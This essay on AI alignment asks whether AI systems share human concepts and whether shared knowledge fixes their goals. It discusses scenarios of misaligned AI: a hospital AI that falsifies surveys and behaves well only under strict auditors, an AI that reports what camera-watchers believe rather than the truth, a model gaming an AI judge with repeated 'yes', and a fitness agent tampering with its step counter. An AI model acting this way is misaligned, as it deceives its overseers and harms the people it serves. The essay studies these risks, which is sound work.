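A critic objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent both, because how people see themselves affects what they do. This seems right, and it makes it hard to believe that an AI could manipulate people without modeling their values. Bushnaq thought this representation would at least be there for researchers to find, and perhaps to use, but he did not infer that the AI would share those values.

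Yudkowsky's answer is much milder than point 33 of his "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), where he called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and suggested that nothing inside GPT-3 would translate well into human thinking. Randall noticed the contrast but was unsure whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind, since Yudkowsky had described the 2022 list as a rant and made the later comment in a conversation. Point 33 may also be mainly about how the machine thinks. A mind could have many familiar concepts but use them in a very unfamiliar way, just as two people can share the concept of a prime number but test for one in quite different ways.

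A commenter asked whether two humans should then expect the same trouble with each other, since their brains also differ. Kokotajlo took the replies to mean that the problem is one of degree, and asked how much difference is too much. Measurements might help show how large the difference is, though that is only part of his question.

### Comparing what is near what

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position in a space with many dimensions. Inputs that the network treats as similar end up near each other. The positions mean nothing outside that network, but researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they put the same inputs close together.

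*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares how vision models and language models arrange 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, the comparison uses the ten other pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the ten other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 3/10, or 0.3. The score for the two models is the average overlap across all 1,024 pairs. Models with unrelated arrangements would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, and models that agreed on every neighbour would score 1.

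The highest score was about 0.16, which is roughly sixteen times chance but means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues were impressed instead by the trend. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a truer world behind appearances. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

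"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains why AI models develop similar representations in a way that is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple ones. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose lighthouses appear in 1 per cent of scenes, cliffs in 1 per cent, and both together in 0.5 per cent. If the two were independent, they would appear together in only 0.01 per cent of scenes, so the pair is 50 times as common as chance predicts. The natural logarithm of this ratio, about 3.9, is the pair's pointwise mutual information. One kind of model, trained to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs, learns a representation in which the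 similarity of two things equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, the ratios are the same in pictures as in words, so a model of this kind trained on pictures and another trained on words would learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't match this neatly. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example a reviewer gave Huh and colleagues. Photographs often can't convey concepts of value. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

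### How far the agreement goes

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several popular similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, a high score by chance becomes more likely.

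The remedy is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, recompute the score many times, and treat the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed as the new zero. If that level is 0.5 and the real score is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. For one common score that compares the overall layout of two spaces, this correction reduced the correlation with a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Networks of different kinds thus increasingly place the same items near each other, but the correction removes most of the evidence that their overall layouts are also alike.

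Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have just a few other vehicles near it, so two models can pick the same neighbours because there are no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. With so many candidates, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between neighbours picked from pictures and those picked from text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

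Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than ten out of a thousand, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues would probably agree, since the overlap held steady when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the set instead of a fixed number of neighbours. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The scores for models of the same kind support this conclusion, because they did not collapse under the stricter test. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not explain the whole gap.

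They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend, because their overlap with vision models levels off even as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on long, careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when another model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Overlap had no significant link with scores on maths problems, which suggests that it tracks knowledge of the visible world more than general ability. On the better captions, overlap exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models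 of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues went back to sets of 1,024 pictures, so their results don't contradict the finding that agreement on fine detail is poor.

None of these studies finds that more capable models have clearly drifted apart, which is what one might expect to see if Wentworth's pessimistic story already applied to current systems. At worst, the overlap levels off. Superintelligent systems could still differ, and AI systems could converge with one another without converging on human concepts. Modern doctors agree with one another about viruses because they have abandoned the theory of the four humours. Very capable AIs might likewise agree on concepts that people have never had.

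### Translation without a dictionary

Wentworth's argument is about translation, which researchers have tested directly for text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single position, called an embedding, so that computers can search for passages with similar meanings. Different models use incompatible coordinates. The researchers gave a translator program a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passages in common. The program had to infer how the two coordinate systems corresponded from the shapes of the two collections alone.

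The researchers trained the translator to produce output that was hard to tell from the target model's genuine embeddings, to recover the original embedding after translating there and back, and to keep nearby passages close together. They then tested it on new text by checking whether each translated embedding was nearer to the correct passage than to any other candidate. Most tests used 8,192 candidates, so guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries.

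| Test | Share of passages correctly identified, from the worst pair of models to the best |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based text, like the training data | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| Wikipedia-based text, with one model trained partly on images | 0% to 72% |

In the first row, some pairs of models had such different raw coordinates that comparing them directly did no better than guessing, yet the translator matched nearly every passage. This is good evidence that text models share enough structure to allow translation without examples of matching pairs. But with medical records, the translator matched fewer than 30 per cent of records in eleven of the twenty pairings, although even the weaker translations usually did much better than chance. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues had to pick the best of several attempts.

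Every model in the experiment learned from human language, and the researchers claim convergence only for networks with the same kind of data and the same training objective. The result counts against the idea that different networks develop concepts that nobody could match up. The experiment didn't test whether the concepts of a system that learned mainly by acting in the world, with little human text, would be as easy to translate.

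### Comparisons with people

The experiments described so far compared machines with each other. One of Huh and colleagues' smaller studies instead compared how language models arrange colour words with a map of colours that specialists designed to match human perception. The two arrangements were roughly alike. Statistics of which colours occur near each other in photographs gave a similar layout. A system that cannot see can thus recover some of the structure of human colour vision from text, which fits Bushnaq's view that one can learn facts about human minds from outside.

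Researchers also compare networks with brains. In a typical experiment, people listen to a story while a scanner records their brain activity, and a language model processes the same story. The researchers fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal numbers, then test it on passages they held back. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses such comparisons to test the Platonic hypothesis. If better models approach an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, the factors that improve models should also bring them closer to brains.

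Huh and colleagues report substantial agreement between networks and brains, particularly in vision, and mention a proposal that the match depends more on how general a model's representations are than on its particular task. A good match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula with thousands of inputs can find useful signals in a network organised nothing like a brain. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such fits can inflate the apparent resemblance. Even a fit that isn't inflated shows only that the network contains information the brain also uses, and not whether both use it in the same way.

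Arithmetic provides a clear case of an AI system not sharing human concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the answer roughly, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and it had learned the explanation from human text.

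This supports interpreting point 33 as a claim that the AI's way of thinking is foreign. It also weakens models' self-reports as evidence, since a fluent account in human terms may describe how people would have done the task. But the concepts involved are familiar. Schoolchildren understand "about ninety" and "ends in 5", and the researchers could recognise both ideas inside the network. People are also often wrong about their own methods, such as how they catch a ball. A foreign procedure built from familiar concepts is much less worrying for interpretability than the untranslatable mind in Wentworth's argument.

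### Concepts of value

These measurements mostly concern pictures, their captions and passages of factual text. Yudkowsky already expects overlap on things like lighthouses, cars and colours, so the results count against a literal reading of point 33 but provide almost no evidence against his later position. To test that position, researchers would need to measure concepts such as consent, dignity or deception, and compare AI systems with people as well as with one another.

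Nearest-neighbour scores would be a poor test of whether a model shares the human concept of consent. Suppose that one patient agrees to an operation after an honest explanation and another agrees after a doctor has misled her. Both descriptions include a hospital, a patient, a doctor and a signature, so a model could reasonably place them close together, even though the difference between them is what matters most to anyone who cares about consent. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree least on fine distinctions within a category. Their finding may not carry over to consent, but it shows that a high score on coarse categories would guarantee little about finer distinctions.

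An average score can also hide the cases that matter most for a powerful optimiser. If an AI's concept of a good outcome agrees with ours on 99.9 per cent of a million possible plans, it disagrees on a thousand. If the AI wrongly rates some of those thousand above every good plan, a search for the highest-rated plan will pick one of them, however well the two concepts match elsewhere.

Philosophers have a related difficulty called the disjunction problem. If a thought occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night, does it mean "horse", or "horse or cow on a dark night"? According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), researchers cannot settle such questions with similarity scores of the kind used to support the Platonic hypothesis. With values, the two possible concepts might be "what is good for people" and "what people approve of when they see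 it". In ordinary text the two nearly always go together, so a network could have either concept and get much the same scores. They differ when someone can win approval by deceiving people, so researchers would have to look at such cases to find out which concept the network has.

Evidence of shared concepts is still good news for AI safety. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. But an AI that learns from human writing probably has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harm early in its training, before developers try to shape its motives. He thinks this makes human-like concepts more likely to structure those motives, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

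## Same knowledge, different objective

One argument for catastrophe relies only on the fact that any kind of mind, alien or not, can understand a concept without caring about it. To choose between actions, an agent must predict the results of each and rank those results. An AI could agree with us about every prediction and still rank the results in a way that is disastrous for us.

Decision theorists express this as a formula. The expected value of an action *a* is

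EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means summing the products over all possible outcomes. The agent picks the action with the highest total. P comes from its world model and U is its objective, so two agents can share P and differ only in U.

A chess program playing against itself comes close to a case of two players with the same knowledge and different objectives. Both sides use the same program to evaluate the position, so if it gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning, both sides have that estimate. Their objectives are still opposed, because Black's objective U is White's with the sign reversed. Giving either side more knowledge of chess would not change that.

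In 2023, Cannell gave the more extreme example of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI predicts as a Solomonoff inductor does, then chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Cannell pointed out that all AIXI agents have the same world model but can have different rewards, so they would make different plans and might end up killing each other. This was a concession, since he believes that language models and brains also learn much the same model of the world.

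The example needs a small correction because, in Hutter's version, reward is part of what the agent observes, so agents with different rewards have slightly different experiences to predict. They share exactly the same world model only if they have made the same observations and each calculates its own reward from them. The example works with that change, but it concerns an ideal agent that no computer could run, so it doesn't settle whether knowledge and objectives separate as neatly in a trained network.

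### Output heads

The closest thing to this separation in a neural network is the split between the trunk and the output head. The trunk turns an input into an internal representation, often a list of several thousand numbers, and the output head turns that list into a word, a score or an action.

The last part of a language model, called its head, scores every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, which scores answers during later training, developers typically take a trained language model and replace this head with one that produces a single number. They then show the model pairs of answers that people have compared, and adjust it until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual method, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer that answer, and a two-point lead to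 88 per cent. If the rest of the network passes 4,096 numbers to the new head, the head needs only about that many adjustable numbers, in a network that may have seven billion.

A network can also have several heads. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, has a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that estimates who will win. The heads share a trunk, so both can use whatever the network has learned about the position.

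*Varieties of Doom*, an essay by JDP, applies this picture to the dispute about alien minds. JDP accepts that different networks learn similar representations of the world, and suggests that they diverge in their output heads, where each does its particular job. As evidence, JDP mentions that engineers could adapt older image classifiers to new tasks by retraining only the head. But in JDP's view this convergence doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the shared knowledge could still be combined with a vast range of goals, including pointless ones such as making paperclips. JDP puts the probability that the first human-level systems will have a goal like that below 1 per cent.

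This argument is reconstructed from JDP's remark and Cannell's. It assumes that knowledge and objectives can vary independently, that training by reward determines which objective a system gets, and that two objectives can favour the same actions throughout training but different ones afterwards. If all this is true, an AI with entirely human concepts could still end up with a harmful objective.

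### Two heads in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to choose between two plans. For each plan, the AI's world model predicts how well the patients will be and how they will appear to rate the hospital in a published survey, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Patients' wellbeing | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients | 8 | 7 |
| Falsify the survey | 2 | 10 |

A head that scores plans by wellbeing scores treating the patients above falsifying the survey, by 8 to 2, while a head that scores them by ratings puts falsifying the survey ahead, by 10 to 7. Both heads use the same predictions, and the world model represents falsifying the survey as a fraud that leaves patients ill. The ratings head's ranking therefore doesn't result from a missing fact that someone could supply.

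A head can also give some weight to both wellbeing and ratings. If wellbeing gets weight *w* and ratings get the rest, treating the patients scores 7 + *w* and falsifying the survey scores 10 − 8*w*, so treatment wins only if *w* is more than one third. With *w* at 30 per cent, the head would care somewhat about the patients but still choose the fraud, by 7.6 to 7.3.

With an auditor, fraud might be discovered, which would reduce the hospital's rating to 0. If the world model predicts a 40 per cent chance of discovery, the expected rating from fraud is 0.6 × 10, or 6. Treating the patients scores 7, so the ratings head now ranks it higher. Fraud ranks higher again if the predicted chance of discovery falls below 30 per cent. The system's good behaviour under a strict auditor is thus poor evidence of what it would do under a lax one, and a better world model would help it distinguish strict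 auditors from lax ones.

The same argument applies to people. A hospital manager whose bonus depended on the survey could make the same calculation, with the same understanding of what illness is like. Most managers would have other motives that stopped them, but those motives would be part of U and would not come from understanding illness.

### Are knowledge and objectives separable?

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only that a capable agent with almost any goal is possible. Yudkowsky also defends a strong form, that the goal need not make the agent twisted or inefficient. The argument about output heads requires something like the strong form to be true of trained networks, because otherwise changing the objective might damage the knowledge that makes the system dangerous.

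Some experiments on image networks are encouraging for this view. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak froze two trained networks and connected the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other through a simple trainable layer. Good networks with the same architecture could work together this way even after very different kinds of training. One network's upper layers can therefore use knowledge that another network acquired. But these networks did not make plans, so the result is evidence about knowledge and tasks, and applies to knowledge and goals only by analogy.

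Tasks can also influence how a network represents the facts. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes a small artificial world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The researchers trained networks on seven geometric tasks in this world, and different tasks produced different internal maps. But when they trained each network on several tasks, the maps became more alike, even between networks with no task in common. By analogy, a system that had only learned to raise survey scores might have a poor concept of health, whereas one that had learned from a huge variety of text would have many other reasons to acquire a good one. Separability is most plausible in general systems, which are also the systems people worry about.

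We can't separate an agent's knowledge from its objective by observing its behaviour alone. For example, two men might both carry umbrellas, even though each counts the nuisance as a loss of 4 points. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and would lose 10 points by getting wet. The other thinks the chance is only 10 per cent but would lose 50 points. Each expects to lose 5 points without an umbrella, so they act the same way despite their different beliefs and values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018. If we don't know how rational an agent is, its behaviour fits many combinations of goals and planning methods, and choosing the simplest combination doesn't identify the right one.

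If a chatbot has goals, they must come from how the whole network turns a situation into a choice, not from the output head alone. The same next-word head produces the lines of a saint or a murderer, depending on what the rest of the network gives it. Carlsmith describes pessimists as expecting a tangle of drives and heuristics that happened to earn reward in training, which is very different from a utility function that one could remove and replace.

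So the output head is a simplified model of the problem, and we shouldn't expect every AI to have a part that corresponds to it. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that the same knowledge can serve different patterns of choice. A network that can write both the saint and the murderer meets that condition. The separation would be more literal in an agent that combined a network with a search for plans, as AlphaGo Zero combines one with a search for moves. JDP's summary of Yudkowsky's case includes the claim that a thorough enough search could get unkind results out of a kind network.

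### Does reward choose the objective?

Alex Turner argues in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that training an AI to get high ratings does not necessarily make it want high ratings. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system need not even know that reward exists.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot is doing this, its computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could now seize the button and press it, but he asks why it would want to. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it more in future, which wouldn't help it put rubbish in bins.

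People often behave as Turner's view would predict. JDP observes that we could plan to get heroin and know it would be intensely rewarding, but most of us choose not to take it because we have learned to fear the consequences. JDP still believes that a strong planner aimed directly at reward would tamper with whatever records the reward. This is compatible with Turner's argument that training may not produce a planner with that aim.

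If Turner is right, we can't infer that the hospital's AI will pursue high ratings just because the hospital uses survey ratings as the reward. The AI might come to value treating patients, if that is what it was doing whenever it was rewarded. But by the same reasoning, a developer who rewards wellbeing can't assume that the AI will value wellbeing. Turner's objection therefore defeats the simple claim that reward selects the objective, but not the weaker claim that reward influences what the system will pursue, in ways nobody can yet predict with confidence.

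Pope is more hopeful about controlling it. Yudkowsky uses people's liking for ice cream as an example of training that produces unintended desires. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope argues that evolution gave us circuits that reward us for eating sugar and fat. Eating ice cream activates those circuits, which makes people more inclined to eat it again. Without the reward, they would not have acquired the taste, so he advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions learned from data and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

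The hospital example shows how hard this could be, because a developer can withhold reward from a fraud only if someone notices it. If the scorers see only the survey, they will give the falsified one a 10.

Pope also rejects the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky relies on, partly because, as Carlsmith also argues, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. He adds that evolution could adjust only our innate rewards and how we learn. He compares this to trying to land an aeroplane at a particular airport when you can only change the shape of its fuselage at take-off and don't know where the airport is. He says developers, by contrast, can act directly on an AI's values and thinking.

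This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for AI, but "directly" is too strong. Training adjusts the numbers that produce behaviour, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour get the same adjustments. If a system learns the concept of honesty early, training can attach the system's motives to it, but the system may learn just as early what the scorers will take for honesty.

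To illustrate the difficulty, one commenter in a debate about AI concepts said he knew his neighbour would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour had no way to make him want to hand it over. AI developers, unlike the neighbour, have access to the numbers that determine what an AI does. The commenter replied that access isn't enough, because someone who could change every number in a language model still might not know which changes would turn it into a helpful assistant.

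### Values that come with the text

Cannell thinks language models can pick up values along with knowledge, whereas the discussion so far has suggested that training first provides neutral knowledge and then adds an objective. The human thoughts recorded in text contain plans and judgements about what matters, so a network that learns to continue the text learns to produce those too. A nurse's account of a bad night on the ward, for example, is full of opinions about what she ought to have done. Cannell concludes that imitation by itself can give a model human values to some degree, and that developers can have a good deal of control through their choice of text.

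Cannell is right that the network is not blank when reward training starts. But people who falsify surveys also write emails, and a good predictor has to be able to continue them. Imitation gives the network many objectives it can act on, and something else has to determine which it will act on when it has real power. His hope is reasonable if decent behaviour is much more common in the text, or if developers can reliably call it up, but it does not follow from prediction alone.

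How much the text matters also depends on how much training comes after it. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* described current practice as building the world model first, then adding the policy, which determines what the system does, as a thin patch. A thin patch would leave most of the imitated character in place. But another commenter cited xAI's presentation of its model Grok 4, in which the company reported using as much computing power for reward training as for pretraining. JDP agreed that this matters, because systems that learn from their own attempts in reward training are less likely to converge than systems that all learn from the same giant body of text.

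### When good scores cannot tell objectives apart

During training, the hospital's AI might compare only honest plans, for which ratings are always one point below wellbeing. For example, hiring nurses scores 8 for wellbeing and 7 for ratings, while cutting the cleaning budget scores 5 and 4. Both heads score hiring nurses exactly three points higher, and so does every mixture of the two. After a million comparisons like this, the developers would be as uncertain about the AI's objective as they were after the first.

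Adding an example of fraud to the training data would help. If people correctly mark the falsified survey as worse than treating the patients, they rule out every head that gives wellbeing a weight below one third. But a head that weights wellbeing and ratings equally passes this test and still scores a milder fraud, which leaves patients at 6 and raises ratings to 10, above honest treatment, by 8 to 7.5. Each new example narrows the range of possible objectives, but the developers have to think of the examples before the AI encounters the real situations.

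Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a divergence of this kind in 2022. They trained a system to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. The mistake was less common when they varied the coin's position during training. The system had no language and may have had no useful concept of a coin, so the experiment shows that the divergence can happen, but not that a system with human concepts would be equally prone to it.

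A richer world model might even make one form of the problem worse. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security cameras will show. Its developers add a second output that answers questions, and train it on cases where they can check whether the diamond is still there. This output might learn to report what the AI's world model implies, or it might learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both kinds of answer are the same until a thief tampers with a camera and takes the diamond. Then the second kind would say the diamond is safe. Learning to answer that way requires a good model of human beliefs, which convergence between human and AI concepts would provide.

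These examples don't show how often objectives will diverge in practice. Children learn honesty from a small number of ordinary cases, and many remain fairly honest as adults in situations their parents never imagined. An AI might extend what it has learned just as sensibly, but the examples show that good scores in training can't establish that it will.

### The dispute over knowing and caring

Much of this would be familiar to Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, who often say that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, challenged them in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" (2023). He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value, but argued that they had also expected it to be very hard for people to specify those values in a form a machine could use. By 2023, people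 could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as most people would give. Barnett thought this was substantial progress on a problem they had considered central, and that they should have become more optimistic.

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictive model, and that MIRI had always been concerned with preferences. He said a good predictive model helps only in the way that low-friction ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The comparison overstates his own view, since he thinks alignment is possible in principle, but it shows that he considers shaping an AI's preferences the hard problem.

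Both sides can quote the early writings. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of friendly AI was "one of communication", because no set of training examples could fully convey a category such as "good", which sounds like a worry about knowledge. In the comments, however, he allowed that an AI would find it natural to learn what people approve of. He worried that this category includes successful bribes and deceptions, and that the AI would have no reason to separate out the approval people would stand by on reflection. In 2013, Bensinger wrote "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", whose title places the problem in the AI's objective rather than its knowledge.

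Barnett's challenge is easier to assess if we ask when the knowledge becomes available and who can use it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose programmers told it to make people happy, and which reduces people to an endless recording of a drugged mental state. The AI may well know that the programmers did not mean this, but it follows the goal they wrote. JDP reads the book as assuming that they had to write the goal in ordinary code before any machine understood happiness, and that by the time one did, it would be too powerful for them to change its goal. Pretrained networks have changed that order, because they contain a fairly good concept of happiness while they are still weak enough to retrain.

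Several readers objected that Bostrom had said outright that the AI would understand, and JDP convinced some of them only after a long exchange that the point was about timing. That point is a good one, and it supports Barnett. Developers now have a description of human values that a machine can apply, and they have it early enough to use it. JDP thinks this has turned a problem that seemed impossible even in principle into one that is "merely tricky", but rejects the idea that it will solve itself.

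Using the description is still difficult. One commenter objected that nobody can extract the exact concept from a network, or train a new system to pursue a concept in an older system's world model. As a rough substitute, developers have one language model grade another's answers and reward the ones it rates highly. This went wrong in JDP's own work, where a model learned to fill its output with the word "yes", which made the judging model answer "yes" to any question. The habit began as occasional repetition and grew because it was rewarded. The judge presumably understood the task well enough, but the other model had been trained to get a "yes" from it.

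Cannell has proposed avoiding the need for a detailed description of values by having an AI maximise human empowerment, meaning people's ability to do whatever they may turn out to want. He argues that since many different goals give an agent reason to seek power and options, an AI that increased ours would serve our values without knowing what they were. One difficulty is that people often want to give up options, for example by marrying or keeping a promise. The proposal also gives developers a different U to aim for, but no method for getting the AI to adopt it.

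### One obstacle or two

Giving an AI a chosen goal requires that the AI can represent what people want and that training makes the AI pursue it. Yudkowsky separated these two problems in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Even if the developers' intentions could be translated reasonably briefly into the AI's concepts, he doubted that machine learning could reliably make the AI pursue them. He guessed that this was the larger part of his disagreement with Wentworth.

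Wentworth answered that he and Pope hardly disagreed about it, and said he was much less optimistic than Pope because of his doubts about training. When someone asked where his hopes lay, he mentioned an idea he calls "retargeting the search". Researchers would look inside a trained network for a general procedure that finds ways of reaching a target, then replace the target with the concept they wanted the AI to pursue.

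That plan requires the network to contain the right concept, which a shared ontology would supply, and an objective that researchers can find and replace. If an AI's motives are many interacting drives spread through the network, there may be no single objective to replace. The clean separation between knowledge and objectives that makes the hospital example troubling would also make the AI easier to repair.

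An AI that divides up the world as people do can represent most ordinary human concepts and probably much of what people value, though it may not capture fine distinctions, such as the one between what is good for people and what they approve of. Developers would still have to get the AI to pursue what it represents, although shared concepts make some ways of attempting this possible. Wentworth's pessimistic scenario, in which nobody can even express a human goal in the AI's terms, depends on the AI having alien concepts. The strength of the more general argument, that training will leave an AI with the wrong objective, depends instead on how well developers can control the goals a system acquires.

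## Human-like minds with a fixed objective

If catastrophe depends on how well developers can control an AI's goals, then a mind much like ours should also be dangerous once it is powerful and has the wrong goal. One can test this by imagining minds that learn and think roughly as people do, but with different amounts of power and different goals.

### Two people and a gap in power

The simplest case comes from the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Kokotajlo asked there whether slight differences between two people's concepts would cause the same trouble as differences between a person's and an AI's, if one of the two people had far more power. He imagined working for Yudkowsky and sincerely following every instruction as he himself understood it.

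People already live with a mild form of this problem, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may want something different or know something the principal doesn't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drafting contracts, since neither can put everything they want in a form that will guide the other party. Contracts between people mostly work anyway, because custom, the courts and the agent's common sense fill the gaps. For example, a removal man paid by the box will usually walk around a vase even if nobody told him to.

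*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contrasts a human agent, who has his own interests, with an AI, which has only the values people program into it. In its account, an AI's values conflict with people's because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. This oversimplifies the case of a network that picks up motives from human writing, but it does explain why an AI could work against its owner without any grievance or ambition.

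The removal man also has selfish reasons to spare the vase, because the owner can refuse to pay him or take him to court. If he were powerful enough to ignore both threats, only his goodwill would protect the vase. Dictators show how dangerous it can be to rely on a powerful person's goodwill. Even the worst of them needed soldiers and farmers, but a ruler with capable machines might not need anyone.

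Most of the danger here comes from power. Some comes from ordinary selfishness and favouritism in the objective, and strangeness adds only the small mismatch in concepts that Kokotajlo described. Many people would presumably let the rest of us live, since few ordinary wishes require everyone else's death. In "An even deeper atheism" (2024), Carlsmith says that many humans would do far better with such power than a machine that wanted paperclips.

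### A copied and accelerated upload

An upload, which Bostrom discusses, is an emulation of a person's brain. Nobody can make one yet, but if the copying worked, it would have human motives as well as a human design. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would live through about two years and nine months in a day. Ten thousand copies at that speed would do ten million years of thinking in a year. They would still have to wait for experiments to run and things to be built, so they wouldn't produce ten million years' worth of science, but they would have far more time to plan than any government.

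Copying also removes a check on ambitious people. A would-be dictator has to recruit generals and officials, any of whom may refuse. Ten thousand copies of one person start with the same convictions, so if the original would join a seizure of power, most of the copies probably would too. They can share the work if they want something like an end to poverty, but they are rivals if each wants to be rich. Carlsmith makes the same point about egoists in general, whose goals conflict because each wants good things for himself.

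Byrnes expects that if people could clone an adult instantly, they would want many copies of a generally able, conscientious person who could learn whatever a job required. Much of the economy might then depend on that one person's character.

Developers would at least be able to test that character unusually well. They could put a stored copy through a thousand staged temptations, resetting its memory after each. Byrnes, discussing brain-like AI, has doubts about such tests because a mind that keeps learning is no longer quite the mind its developers tested, even if it has only read the morning newspaper. A critic replied that someone who had watched a person for a year, with access to his thoughts, could still predict his behavior well, because reading a newspaper rarely changes how he walks or whom he trusts. Byrnes answered that the relevant changes happen over years. An upload running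 at a thousand times normal speed would live through years in a matter of days.

The power in this case comes from speed and numbers. The original person's objective matters more than any one person's normally does because so few others balance it. Errors in the scan could make the mind strange, as could centuries of experience that no human has ever had. Choosing a kind and modest original would help a great deal, which is a reason to doubt that a human-like mind would be as dangerous as an alien one regardless of what it wanted.

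### The brain's learning without its drives

Byrnes studies AI that would learn the way the brain does but might not share its innate drives. In his account, most of the human brain starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies something like a reward function. It makes sweet food pleasant, injuries painful and, in most people, the happiness of others pleasant. The learning part builds plans and values around these rewards. Engineers who reproduced only the learning part would have to write the rewards themselves.

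David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on learning by reward, gave an example of such a reward in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). If a user wants to get fit, the agent's reward could depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes objected that no one yet knows how to choose safe rewards for such agents. A sufficiently capable agent with this reward would have reason to tamper with the step counter, or to keep the user on a treadmill, even though it would fully understand that the user objected.

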